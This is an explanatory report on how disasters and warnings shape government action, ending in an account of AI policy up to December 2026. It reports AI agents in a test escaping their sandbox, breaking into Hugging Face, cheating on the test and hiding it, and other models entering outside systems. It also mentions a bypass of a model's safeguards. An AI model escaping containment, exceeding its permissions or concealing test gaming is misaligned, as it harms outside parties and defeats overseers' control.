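News coverage also favours some disasters over others. The networks covered about 30 per cent of earthquakes and volcanic eruptions but less than 5 per cent of epidemics, droughts and food shortages. For an equal chance of coverage, a food shortage had to kill almost 39,000 people for every person killed by a volcano, and a disaster in Africa had to kill 45 times as many people as one in Europe. Fetzer and Garg (2025) found a similar preference in 135 million articles from 466 news sources in 123 countries.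 Coverage since 2016 rose most after earthquakes, accidents and wildfires, and less after floods, droughts and extreme temperatures. Slow-building dangers, including most disease outbreaks, therefore start at a disadvantage in getting officials' attention.

Governments can also exploit this effect. Using data on US news pressure, the economists Ruben Durante and Ekaterina Zhuravskaya found in 2018 that Israeli attacks on Palestinian targets were more likely just before days when important scheduled events would dominate the US news.

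### What voters reward

Healy and Malhotra (2009), in *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy*, asked whether American voters reward a president's party for preparing for disasters or for helping afterwards. They combined election results from about 3,100 counties with records of federal spending and disaster damage for the five presidential elections from 1988 to 2004. In those years the government spent an average of $3.05 billion a year on relief and $195 million on preparedness.

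The design compares each county with itself over time and removes the nationwide change in each election. Counties that always vote Republican, or years when voters everywhere turned against the president, therefore do not distort the result. Raising relief in a county from $1 to $10 per person gained the president's party about 0.77 percentage points, or roughly one vote for every $27,000. Preparedness spending gained the party nothing, and the estimate is precise enough to rule out an effect close to that of relief.

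A 1 per cent increase in preparedness spending over two presidential terms nevertheless cut disaster damage in the following term by about 0.105 per cent. Average damage was $47.0 billion per term, so an extra $6.7 million of spending saved about $49.4 million, or $7.37 per dollar. Because flood defences last longer than one term, Healy and Malhotra put the full value of each dollar at about $15, allowing for interest and wear. The standard error implies a wide range for the one-term saving, from about $1.60 to $13 per dollar. The next dollar would probably save less than the average one, since governments tend to do the most urgent projects first.

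This evidence is weaker than the Olympics study's because relief was not assigned to counties at random. Counties that had supported the president's party got more of it, and although Healy and Malhotra controlled for earlier votes, that cannot account for every reason for favouritism. But relief seems to win votes elsewhere too. Germany's Social Democrats gained about 7 percentage points in districts flooded in August 2002, where their government had sent generous aid, and kept roughly a quarter of that gain three years later.

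The finding may also have less to do with prevention versus relief than with who receives the money. Voters rewarded relief paid directly to individuals, but not collective relief such as clearing debris. Almost all preparedness spending pays for collective goods, so voters might simply like receiving cheques. In a later survey experiment, *Retrospection, Fairness, and Economic Shocks*, Bechtel and Mannino (2022) found that Americans' judgements of disaster relief reflect their ideas of fairness, which suggests that self-interest is not the only motive.

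A disaster in one place can make people elsewhere willing to pay for prevention. In January 2005 experts called the weak levees of California's Central Valley a "ticking time bomb". Large-scale action came only after Hurricane Katrina flooded New Orleans that August. In 2006 Californians approved $4.1 billion in bonds for flood control, with 64 per cent in favour, and the measure passed easily in Los Angeles, which would gain little directly. In the average American county, though, disaster damage led to more relief but had no significant effect on preparedness spending.

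Even in New Orleans, concern about flooding faded. In late 2006, 30 per cent of residents listed repairs to the levees and pumps among their top two priorities for rebuilding. By mid-2008, only 2 per cent of voters there named flood protection as their top concern. The two questions differed, so the fall is probably smaller than it looks.

### Mass shootings and gun laws

In *The Impact of Mass Shootings on Gun Policy* (2019; journal version 2020), Luca, Malhotra and Poliquin matched mass shootings with 20,409 gun bills introduced in the 50 state legislatures between 1990 and 2014, of which 3,199 became law. They counted shootings that killed at least four people, three or more of them unrelated to the attacker, and excluded gang and drug crime.

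The researchers compare the change in the number of gun bills in a state that had a mass shooting with the change in other states over the same period. Suppose gun bills rise by 10 per cent nationwide one year, but by 26.5 per cent in a state that had a shooting the year before. The researchers would attribute only the extra 15 per cent (1.265 ÷ 1.10 = 1.15) to the shooting. This works if gun bills would otherwise have followed similar trends in both groups of states, which is plausible because nobody can predict where a mass shooting will happen. Of the 32 economic, social and political factors they checked, only unemployment predicted shootings, and higher unemployment went with fewer gun bills. They also added fictional shootings to the data at random 1,000 times, to check that the method did not find effects where there were none.

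One study found that a mass shooting raised the number of gun bills by about 15 per cent, or 2.4 bills in an average state. Mass shootings cause only about 0.13 per cent of American gun deaths, but the study suggests, very roughly, that one death in a mass shooting prompts as many bills as 125 deaths in ordinary gun homicides.

In states where Republicans controlled the legislature, the number of laws loosening gun restrictions roughly doubled in the year after a shooting. There was no significant change under Democratic legislatures. The number of laws tightening restrictions did not change significantly either, except after shootings that killed ten or more people, a result based on only 11 cases. The researchers could classify only some of the laws, because the two people who read each law's summary disagreed 48 per cent of the time.

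These results fit the political part of Kingdon's model. An event can open a policy window, but the people in office decide which policies to pass, and they may prefer the opposite of what the event's victims want. Republican lawmakers drew a different lesson from the shootings, arguing that more armed citizens would stop attackers sooner.

The study cannot detect national responses, because its design subtracts any change that happened in every state at once. In June 2022, a month after a gunman killed 21 people at a school in Uvalde, Texas, Congress passed its first significant gun law in nearly 30 years. The state pattern may also have changed since 2014. After the 2018 shooting at a high school in Parkland, Florida, the state's Republican legislature raised the minimum age for buying rifles and allowed courts to take guns from dangerous people. A year later it let more teachers carry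 guns. Poliquin told UCLA Anderson Review that advocates of gun control had become better organised and would be ready to promote specific policies each time the subject made the news. Birkland saw the same difference between earthquakes, which had organised advocates for policy change, and hurricanes, which did not.

It is less certain whether shootings change votes. Yousaf (2021), in *Sticking to One's Guns*, estimated that a mass shooting lowered the Republican vote share by 1.7 percentage points in the county where it happened. Yousaf also compared successful attacks with failed ones, reasoning that luck often decides which attacks succeed, and got similar results. If this is right, the failed attacks, which were near misses, changed few votes. In 2024, however, the political scientists Hans Hassell and John Holbein re-examined research of this kind and found that places with shootings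 had often been moving towards the Democrats already. Most of the apparent effect disappeared once they allowed for this.

### Rare and unprecedented dangers

These methods need many similar events, and the largest events are too rare or too unusual to fit. Eisensee and Strömberg left 11 September 2001 out of their measure of news pressure because the networks had abandoned their normal half-hour broadcasts. Hurricane Katrina was an exception to Healy and Malhotra's finding that voters reward relief spending. The government sent more than $94.8 billion in relief to the Gulf Coast, and the president's party still lost heavily in 2006 and 2008. Healy and Malhotra suggest that voters remembered news coverage of the slow and disorganised rescue. They also suggest that governments may overfund preparedness that people can see, such as airport security after September 2001. For ordinary disasters,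 governments spent too little on preparedness.

The decisions in these studies were also easier than most of those in the history of technology. An ambassador who declared a disaster could at first release only $25,000, under rules that already existed. A state legislator can introduce a gun bill with little effort. Creating a regulator, closing an industry or persuading a rival government to accept inspections is harder. News coverage probably matters for such decisions too, but an estimate based on storms and floods cannot show how much.

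Researchers have no agreed set of unfamiliar events to compare, because officials can interpret such events in opposite ways, whereas everyone agrees on what an earthquake is. Healy and Malhotra used past damage to calculate the value of preparing for floods, but an unprecedented danger has caused none. Advocates of prevention therefore have to rely on forecasts, and voters who give little credit for levees that demonstrably work may give even less for protection against something that has never happened.

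## AI warnings and government responses, 2022 to December 2026

Until 2026, most warnings about advanced AI were assessments by researchers or demonstrations of what a new model could do. In 2026, AI systems that companies were testing broke into other companies' computers. Government responses to AI warnings ranged in force from statements and voluntary pledges to executive actions, binding laws and appropriated money. By early December 2026, the US government had responded to that year's incidents mostly with statements, pledges and executive actions.

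### From ChatGPT to DeepSeek

OpenAI released the chatbot ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, and within about two months it had an estimated 100 million users. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit group, published an open letter asking laboratories to pause training of systems more powerful than OpenAI's GPT-4 for at least six months. More than 30,000 people eventually signed it. In May the Center for AI Safety published a one-sentence statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed it. No major laboratory paused, but governments began to act within months.

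In July 2023 seven companies promised the White House that they would test their models before release, and a year later 16 had made that promise. On 30 October 2023 President Biden signed an executive order that required developers of the most powerful models to give the government their safety test results. He relied on the Defense Production Act, a Korean War law, so he did not need Congress. Two days later Britain opened a summit at Bletchley Park, where 28 countries, including the United States and China, and the European Union signed a nonbinding declaration that advanced AI could cause serious and even catastrophic harm.

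Little public money followed the warnings. Britain put £100 million into a task force that became its AI Safety Institute, which tests new models. In 2024, Congress let a federal agency spend up to $10 million on an American institute. The White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces New AI Actions* (2024) describes nearly $100 million for "public interest technology" as commitments from across the technology sector rather than an appropriation.

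President Trump revoked Biden's order on 20 January 2025, the first day of his new term. The British and American institutes both continued under new names without the word "safety".

On the same day, the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model that roughly matched one of OpenAI's best and had apparently cost far less to train. A week later the chipmaker Nvidia lost nearly $600 billion in market value, the largest one-day loss by any company. The investor Marc Andreessen called R1 "AI's Sputnik moment", and Trump called it a wake-up call for American industry.

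Sputnik is a better comparison for the alarm over DeepSeek's release than for the US government's response. Congress passed no law after the release comparable to those that followed Sputnik. Trump's main measures to speed up AI development also came too early to be a reaction to the market's alarm. He announced Stargate, a privately funded plan to spend up to $500 billion on data centres, on 21 January, and signed an order to remove barriers to American leadership in AI on 23 January. The administration's AI Action Plan followed in July. DeepSeek probably made this policy easier to defend, and it gave opponents of regulation a concrete example of Chinese competition. Several governments also banned the company's app from official devices, mainly over concerns about where its data went.

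### The export controls of June 2026

Anthropic's Mythos model could find and exploit software weaknesses so quickly that the company at first gave it only to selected partners, for securing important systems. This was an assessment warning, since it was based on tests rather than an attack. NDTV's *Trump signs order giving government access to AI models before release* reports that concern about Mythos prompted the executive order Trump signed on 2 June 2026. Under the order, companies can let the government examine their most powerful models for up to 30 days before release. A leaked draft had set the period at 90 days, while companies had wanted 14.

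The order was voluntary, and the White House had abruptly postponed announcing it a few weeks earlier. According to CGTN (2026), White House staff had thought that David Sacks, a venture capitalist who advises Trump on technology, supported the order, and his opposition surprised them. The order also told the Treasury, the National Security Agency and CISA, the civilian agency for network defence, to work with industry to find and fix software flaws.

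Ten days later, on 12 June, the Commerce Department barred all foreign nationals, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, from using Mythos 5 and Fable 5, a version of Mythos with extra safeguards for public release. The government acted after learning that researchers at Amazon had found a way around Fable's safeguards. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it shut both models off for everyone.

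Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) disputes that the finding was serious. The company had reviewed a demonstration in which the model identified a few minor, already known flaws, and it wrote that other public models could find them too. It added that applying the same standard to everyone would "essentially halt all new model deployments". Anthropic had a commercial interest in this view, but it also wrote that the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a statutory process. It complained that the letter it received gave no details of the security concern.

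On 26 June officials agreed to let selected American organisations use Mythos again, and they lifted the controls entirely on 30 June. The Indian Express' *Anthropic set to restore Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026) describes the terms in a letter from Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary. Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks in its models, work with the government on standards for future releases, and report malicious activity. The government had meanwhile asked OpenAI to limit its GPT-5.6 model to approved partners. OpenAI complied but said such a process should not become "the long-term default" (Gold, 2026, *White House lifts export control on Anthropic*).

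The Indian Express calls this the first major use of export control law against AI models rather than chips. It is also the only time in 2026 that the US government forced a leading AI company to withdraw a product. The Commerce Department could act overnight because it already had the legal power, as the Transportation Security Administration did after the Colonial Pipeline attack. But export law governs foreigners' access, so it was poorly suited to a flaw that Americans could exploit just as easily. The controls probably would not have happened without Amazon's report, but some form of government checking before release was coming anyway, because Trump had already signed the June order.

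### The intrusion into Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased prototype, could carry out cyberattacks. The models ran as AI agents in an environment that was supposed to be sealed off from the internet, and OpenAI had left some safeguards off for the test. The agents got out and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers. They also reached a customer of a second company, Modal. Hugging Face stopped the intrusion before OpenAI noticed what its agents were doing.

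Hugging Face announced the breach without knowing whose agent was responsible, and OpenAI (2026) published its own notice on 21 July. OpenAI brought in the security company CrowdStrike and two research groups, METR and Redwood Research, to check its findings. People first believed that one or two agents had been involved. On 26 August, METR reported that about 700 agents had attacked Hugging Face over six days, according to the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026).

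METR's president, Chris Painter, later told senators that OpenAI had launched about 10,000 agents, and that roughly 1,200 of them had joined an unauthorised message board and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. He said the agents worked out ways to cheat on the test and spent days trying to hide it, and that the attack on Hugging Face was "just an offshoot" of that effort.

The incident harmed Hugging Face, but it was also a near miss, because nobody has reported deaths or damage to essential services. Researchers distinguish reassuring near misses from worrying ones, and this one can be read either way. Hugging Face's defences worked, which is reassuring. However, OpenAI missed a large attack by its own systems for days, and the agents' choice of target seems to have depended more on the test they were trying to beat than on any safeguard. The worrying reading looks better supported,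 although OpenAI had set the models a hacking task with safeguards off, so the episode is weaker evidence about how ordinary products behave.

Other companies then looked at their own tests. Between the end of July and early September, Anthropic disclosed four cases in which Claude models had entered outside systems without permission. The models had been told the exercise was a simulation, but a set-up mistake had left them connected to the internet. Anthropic judged that they had discounted evidence that the systems were real, though it found no attempt to conceal anything. Meta and Google also confirmed that their models had entered real companies' systems during tests. The same kind of failure had occurred at four leading developers, and the public learned of most cases only after OpenAI's became news. At a hearing in September, Senator Andy Kim worried that many more incidents might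 never come out.

On 30 July, J.B. Branch of the consumer group Public Citizen wrote that the government's weak response was as striking as the incident. *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident Demands Urgent Congressional Oversight* (Branch, 2026) called for compulsory tests before release, standard incident reports, and legal authority for officials to intervene. None of these proposals was new, so a lack of proposals cannot explain why Congress did not act.

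### Kill switches and a Senate inquiry

A bill did arrive quickly. On 23 July Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act in the House of Representatives. Lieu had been preparing for some time, having helped to lead the House task force that produced 89 recommendations on AI policy, a number that the House Science Committee (2026) gives. According to Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026), the Act would work as follows:

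- Developers of the most powerful models would have to be able to shut them down, and could pay up to $2 million for each day that they could not.
- In an emergency, such as a loss of control, the Department of Homeland Security could order a company to shut down or limit a model. Ignoring the order could cost up to $20 million a day.
- CISA would write the rules on which companies, models and incidents the law covers.

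Giving the rules to CISA could delay the law for years, as it has with the 2022 law on reporting cyber incidents.

In the Senate, John Kennedy, a Republican, offered a simpler bill that would require a kill switch but let companies decide when to use it. On 16 September Kennedy asked for unanimous consent, a shortcut that a single senator can block, and Rand Paul blocked it. Paul asked whether doctors would "have to build a kill switch into drug prescription analysis", and proposed a bipartisan committee to study the risks. Kennedy refused, arguing that another study would mean more delay (Anews, *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks*, 2026). Paul's objection that the bill is too broad is partly fair, because many ordinary programs now contain AI, but the House bill avoids this problem by covering only the most powerful models.

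Senator Bernie Sanders wanted to ban superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, and Senator Josh Hawley had an AI safety bill. The day before Kennedy's attempt, Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday* that senators expected none of the three proposals to advance. None was law in early December 2026.

Hawley, a Republican who chairs a homeland security subcommittee, had more success keeping attention on the incident. In early September he opened an inquiry and gave OpenAI until 1 October to hand over internal messages and technical records. He accused the company of omitting important details from its report and giving the outside reviewers too little access. *Hawley probes OpenAI over Hugging Face breach* (Kapko, 2026) reports that his letter also cited Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had just resigned from Anthropic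 with a widely read warning that AI could kill everyone. OpenAI replied that the incident had been "a warning about the risks that can come with increasingly capable AI", and that it had investigated fully and published its findings.

The subcommittee held its hearing on 30 September. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, declined to appear. *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack* (Liu, 2026) describes a long exchange about who should pay when an agent does damage. Hawley wanted the usual rule that whoever breaks something pays for it. Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, thought that existing laws on negligence, defective products and unfair business practices might already apply to OpenAI. But criminal laws usually depend on a person's intent, which is hard to establish when an agent acted alone. Ohm therefore suggested strict liability,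 under which a company pays whether or not it was careless, for cases of death, injury or damage to critical infrastructure.

Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the testing organisation Apollo Research, told the senators that the recent incidents were "our warning shots". He asked for independent evaluation throughout a model's development and for laboratories to preserve people's ability to read a model's reasoning. That ability may already be declining. In 2025, researchers studying one OpenAI model found reasoning that was not entirely in English and that they could not fully follow.

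China came up repeatedly. Gary Peters, a Democrat, and Joni Ernst, a Republican, both feared that America would fall behind if it slowed down and China did not. Ruben Gallego, a Democrat, doubted that China would press ahead, because a government that tightly restricts the internet seems unlikely to let AI agents operate unchecked in its own economy. His argument applies less to what China might do with AI abroad.

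The courts may act before Congress does. The day before the hearing, a group called Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology sued OpenAI under California's computer-access law. The group is seeking an injunction, not damages, barring OpenAI from entering other people's systems without permission. OpenAI called the suit "completely without merit".

### The White House accord

On 29 September Trump and the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Elon Musk's xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super intelligence" is the president's preferred term for AI, and he signed an executive order the same day directing federal agencies to use it. Other executives, including Satya Nadella of Microsoft and Jeff Bezos of Amazon, attended without signing, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*.

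The accord has four layers. Each company monitors its models' abilities and behaviour during training and use, and makes sure that they do not break into other systems. An internal team checks that this monitoring works. An outside auditor checks it again, and an independent committee of the board receives the reports and makes sure the company fixes any problems. The accord closely resembles the accounting controls that Congress made compulsory for listed companies in 2002, after the energy company Enron collapsed.

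Trump called the accord "morally binding", but nobody can enforce it. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that it creates no government-appointed auditor and sets no testing method, so each company can choose who examines it and how. Arnold & Porter's *What's In A Name?* (2026) describes one way the accord could gain legal weight. Voluntary commitments can shape what courts regard as reasonable conduct, even for companies that never signed. After an accident, a company that had skipped an audit might then find it harder to defend a negligence claim.

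The administration met the signatories again on 3 December, and CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) gives the dates that they set:

- By 31 December 2026 the companies should form the internal team, hire the external auditor and announce how their controls will keep models from entering systems in unexpected ways.
- By 31 January 2027 they should have minimum standards for those controls. They "will aim" to have the board committee meet by the same date to review compliance.

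These deadlines make the accord easier to check than the pledges of 2023. The incidents probably explain part of its content. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* links the clause about models entering other systems to the disclosures by OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta. Without them, the White House would probably still have wanted an arrangement with the companies, because it had been negotiating over Mythos since the spring, but it would have had less reason to ask for outside audits.

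At the December meeting, officials also repeated their assessment that recent discoveries by AI companies about cryptography posed no "immediate and widespread threat".

### The Super Intelligence Force and the midterm elections

On 4 October Trump named Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, to lead a task force called the Super Intelligence Force. It has 120 days, until about the start of February 2027, to report on the risks and opportunities of AI and what the federal government should do about them. Its leaders also include the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission and the Pentagon's chief technology officer.

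The Force is meant to both restrain and accelerate AI, with acceleration as the priority. Cybernews' *Trump announces “Super Intelligence Force” to ensure America dominates in AI* quotes Clayton as saying that "the risk of not being first is high". The members will review how companies report hacks and other incidents to the government and recommend improvements, but only under agencies' existing powers. Officials expect the industry to remain mainly responsible for managing the risks. Hindustan Times' *US intelligence chief Jay Clayton named Trump's AI czar* reports that the Force may continue past its deadline or pass its work to an agency. Neither article's account of the charter gives a budget.

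Republicans lost both houses of Congress in the November 2026 midterm elections, and Democrats take control in January 2027. AI was a more prominent issue in the campaign than before. Unfinished bills expire with the old Congress, so Lieu and the others will have to reintroduce theirs. Lieu will then be in the House majority, which makes a hearing and a vote more likely, though Trump could still veto a bill.

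### An incident channel with China

Trump and the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, met three times between May and November 2026. At the White House on 29 September, they agreed to set up a channel for alerting each other's governments to serious AI incidents. Trump said that day that he did not want to work with Xi on governing AI. He also said at the time that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to keep the American lead.

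Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described the next step on 10 November. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that the US and Chinese governments planned a dialogue to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release. They had by then agreed to create the alert channel, but Bessent did not say it was working. The 1963 hotline, by contrast, had a signed text.

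Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed that people should always take part in military decisions that use AI, and that "no major military operation" should start without a person involved, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. The Chinese account was vaguer. The state news agency Xinhua, quoted in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), reported that Xi had called for the two countries to prevent security risks and keep AI under human control.

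The understanding has a precedent from November 2024, when Biden and Xi agreed that people, not AI, should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. The Shenzhen version seems to cover much more than nuclear weapons, but neither side described a way to verify it. The July intrusion had little influence on it, since the intrusion had nothing to do with armed forces. The alert channel is more likely to be a response to the incidents, though American and Chinese officials had already held talks on AI risks in Geneva in May 2024.

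Competition continued throughout, and three days before the Shenzhen meeting the Commerce Department tightened its limits on advanced chips, including those in foreign data centres that rent computing power to Chinese companies.

### The attack on Britain's benefits department

On the evening of 26 November, Britain's Department for Work and Pensions began taking online services offline because of a cyberattack. People could not use the websites for the state pension and the main welfare payments, and some services were still down two days later. Payments went out as normal. The department put 600 extra staff on its phone lines and said it had no evidence that anyone had stolen personal data.

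Prime Minister Andy Burnham told a parliamentary committee on 30 November that the attackers had used AI tools, judging by the "speed and nature of the activity". LBC's *Cyber attack on DWP was 'AI-enabled', says Burnham* quotes him as "confirming" this. IBTimes UK's *DWP Cyber Attack Raises AI Threat Fears* (2026) cautions that the investigation was not finished and that the government had not named the attackers or the tools. Unlike the July intrusion, this appears to be a case of people using AI to carry out an attack, rather than an AI system acting against its developer's wishes.

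The cyberattack on Britain's pensions department came after a series of official warnings. The country's National Cyber Security Centre had reported a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks since September. It found that AI gave attackers no new abilities, and that the attacks exploited known weaknesses but were faster, cheaper and more persistent. On 3 November it predicted that AI-powered malware would very probably feature in a ransom attack on the country's critical infrastructure by 2028. Daily Sabah's *Cyberattack on UK's pensions department 'enabled' by AI* adds that hackers had recently exposed weaknesses in the systems of supermarkets across Europe.

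Burnham announced several measures within days:

- The department will commission a review by experts, and the head of the civil service will make a rapid assessment of cyber defences across government.
- A new cabinet committee on AI will meet under Burnham's chairmanship.
- Britain will use its presidency of the G20 group of large economies in 2027 to seek an agreement, the "Manchester Compact", on human control of AI, independent oversight and openness by developers.
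- The government will pass its Cyber Security and Resilience Bill.

Only the bill would create enforceable duties, and ministers had introduced it a year earlier. The attack may help it through Parliament, but the government would almost certainly have passed it anyway. Burnham's other ideas are partly older too. The prime minister read the committee a letter the AI Security Institute had sent over the weekend, warning that companies were now using AI to build their next models. The institute exists because of the 2023 warnings, so the earlier spending gave Burnham expert advice when the attack came.

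### Laws that came before the incidents

The strongest rules in force in 2026 came from governments that had acted earlier. In California, Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed an AI safety bill in 2024 and asked a group of experts for advice, which became the report by Bommasani, Singer and colleagues. In September 2025 he signed a narrower law. Since January 2026 the largest developers have had to publish their safety plans and report critical incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in danger. Fines can reach $1 million per violation.

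It is unclear whether the law covers the July intrusion. A loss of control over a model counts as a critical incident only if somebody is killed or injured. A model deceiving its developer can also count, but only if this happens outside a test designed to elicit deception and shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. OpenAI's agents hid their cheating on a test designed to measure something else, so lawyers could argue either way about whether the law applies. A similar New York law, which takes effect in January 2027 and sets a 72-hour deadline for reports, was signed by the governor in December 2025. Earlier that month, Trump had ordered the Justice Department to challenge state laws on AI, and those challenges could weaken both laws.

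The European Union's AI Act became law in August 2024. The European Commission had proposed it in 2021, and ChatGPT's popularity later led lawmakers to add much stronger rules for general-purpose models. Developers of the most powerful models must assess serious risks, protect the models against theft and report serious incidents. Those duties began in August 2025, and under the Act's timetable the Commission could fine developers from August 2026. The duties apply to models on the European market, so it is less clear whether they cover an unreleased prototype under test. In November 2025 the Commission proposed delaying the Act's separate rules for high-risk uses such as hiring, because companies complained that they were not ready.

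China has had binding rules since August 2023. Companies that offer chatbots to the public must pass security assessments and register their models, and since September 2025 they have had to label AI-generated content. These rules deal mostly with the content that AI systems produce for the public and were not written for agents that break into other companies. Like the American and European laws, they predate the 2026 incidents.

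### Sorting the responses

The table separates the responses of 2022 to 2025 from those of 2026. A response goes in the strongest category that it meets.

| Kind of response | 2022 to 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Statement | Bletchley declaration | Shenzhen understanding; agreement to create the US–China channel; plan for a Manchester Compact |
| Voluntary pledge | White House commitments by 16 companies | White House accord |
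| Executive action | Biden's order, since revoked; Trump's orders of January and December 2025 | June order on early access; export controls; Super Intelligence Force; British reviews and cabinet committee |
| Binding law | EU AI Act; laws in California and New York; Chinese rules | No new US federal law; bills pending in Washington and London |
| Appropriated money | £100 million in Britain; up to $10 million for the US institute | No figure for the Force in press accounts of its charter |

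The June order counts as executive action because Trump signed it, but companies may ignore its main provision. In the 2026 column, only the export controls forced a company to do something, and they lasted 18 days. The companies themselves will pay for the teams and auditors called for in the accord.

### The five tests in December 2026

In early December, less than five months after the July intrusion, it was too early to tell whether attention to it would last. The early response was more promising than the response to many computer break-ins, because senators were still investigating in the autumn and the White House was still setting deadlines.

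| Warning | Attention for a year | New money | Binding law | Lasting body | Risk fell | Type of response |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT and the open letters, 2022 to 2023 | Yes | A little | In the EU, not in US federal law | Yes, the British and American institutes | Unknown | Restraint, partly reversed |
| DeepSeek, 2025 | Yes | Mostly private | No | No | Unclear | Acceleration |
| Mythos and Fable, spring and June 2026 | Too early | Unclear | No, the controls ended | No | Unknown | Brief restraint |
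| Hugging Face and similar intrusions, 2026 | Too early | Unclear | No | Too early, the Force is temporary | Unknown | Voluntary restraint |
| British benefits department, 2026 | Too early | Unclear | Not yet, an older bill is pending | Too early | Unknown | Defence |

Several of the "unknown" entries under risk will be hard to fill in. Companies decide which intrusions by their agents to disclose, so a rise in disclosures could mean more incidents or more honesty. The National Cyber Security Centre's report of more AI-assisted attacks is the closest evidence of a trend, and it suggests that risk is rising, but it covers criminals' use of AI, not agents that escape from tests. The accord's auditors could produce better evidence about escapes if companies publish the findings, which the accord's four layers do not clearly require.

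## The dispute over whether AI incidents will move governments

OpenAI and a Senate witness both called the July 2026 intrusion into Hugging Face a warning, but by early December it had led to no new federal law. Some people who want tighter control of AI think the incident was too small and expect a worse one to make governments act. Others expect officials to misread a worse incident or respond to it with more AI, and some think governments could act without any disaster. One mathematical model of an AI race implies that a warning could speed the race up.

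### The hopeful view

The worst dangers of advanced AI are still forecasts, so an official who regulates against them now has to defend immediate costs by pointing to a harm that nobody has seen. Once an AI system has done visible damage, the official can defend the same rule as a response to a known failure. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, takes a version of this view, writing that he would support much stronger regulation if there were stronger evidence of imminent, concrete danger and enough detail about it to write workable rules.

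Branch applied the argument to the July intrusion. Researchers had warned for years that AI systems could combine software flaws into an attack by themselves. Policymakers had often treated this as a problem for later, but now they had to ask whether existing rules could cope with systems that already did it. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called the intrusion the first security incident he had felt "very viscerally".

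The psychologist Philip Tetlock and colleagues found that even severe incidents might not change many minds. They asked sceptics, who put the chance of an AI catastrophe at about 0.1 per cent, how various events would affect that estimate. A series of AI incidents that killed 100,000 people or did more than $10 billion of damage would raise it only to 0.25 per cent. The result is hard to interpret, because sceptics might expect governments to respond to such disasters strongly enough to prevent anything worse, as the hopeful view predicts.

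The deaths from Elixir Sulfanilamide in 1937 support the hopeful view that AI incidents will move governments, because they led Congress to pass a stalled drug bill. The explosion of the steamboat Sultana in 1865 is evidence against that view, because it killed far more people but led to no new law for nearly six years. Reformers had drafted a proposal before each disaster, so the lack of one can't explain the difference, but news of the Sultana competed for attention with Lincoln's assassination.

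### Eight criteria for an effective warning

The 2026 essay *Warning Shots for AI Existential Risk* lists what a warning would need in order to work. It starts from the belief that building AI far more capable than people would kill everyone, and it counts a warning as a success only if governments then restrain AI development enough to prevent that. This is a much higher bar than passing a law. The criteria are:

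- Likely: the event has to be plausible in the first place.
- Timely: it has to happen while governments can still prevent the worst.
- Visceral: it has to make a strong impression on people.
- Sudden: people have to experience it as a single moment. If harm grows gradually, they get used to each step.
- Unexpected: it has to contradict what people believed, by too much for them to dismiss it as bad luck.
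- Attribution: people have to believe that AI caused it, whether or not it did.
- Backlash: it has to make people hostile to further AI development, not enthusiastic about it.
- Response availability: well-placed advocates need a worked-out policy, and the easier policies must already have failed.

The essay leaves the last criterion out of its verdicts on particular events because that criterion depends on advocates, not on the event. The essay has no criterion for who holds office, although that seems to matter a great deal. After mass shootings, for example, Republican state legislatures loosened gun laws.

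The Goldsboro bomber crash of 1961 fits the criteria, because official reassurances kept it from being visceral and little changed. The 1978 American ban on CFCs in most spray cans does not, because it responded to a theory about a slow process. But that ban cost little, and the criteria may matter more when restraint is expensive, as it would be for AI.

### Pandemics, armies and cyberattacks

A pandemic started with the help of AI would easily be visceral, sudden and unexpected, but according to the essay, people probably would not blame AI for it. Scientists still dispute where Covid-19 came from, and a virus designed with AI might look no different from a natural one. An AI company's records might show that the attacker had asked its model for help, but the company might not have kept those records or might hide them. A careful attacker could also split the work between several accounts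 or run a model on a private computer.

Governments would also use AI to develop treatments, which would weaken the backlash against AI. Coping with the disease could also leave them little time for AI policy. The November 2026 US rules on synthetic DNA are early evidence for this. Officials issued them partly out of concern about AI, but the rules restrict purchases of DNA, not AI models.

Military uses of AI make poor warning shots, mainly because they spread gradually and are less likely to provoke a backlash. The American armed forces began developing the Maven Smart System, which uses AI to find targets, in 2017. About 80,000 personnel now use it, but its use grew gradually and much of it is secret. Film of an armed robot confronting a person would be shocking, but people have already seen many of the steps towards it, such as police drones that drop tear gas. Viewers might also blame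 the police force or the manufacturer instead of the AI developer. Ukraine's military credits robots with cutting its casualties by up to 30 per cent, so voters elsewhere may want their own army to have them.

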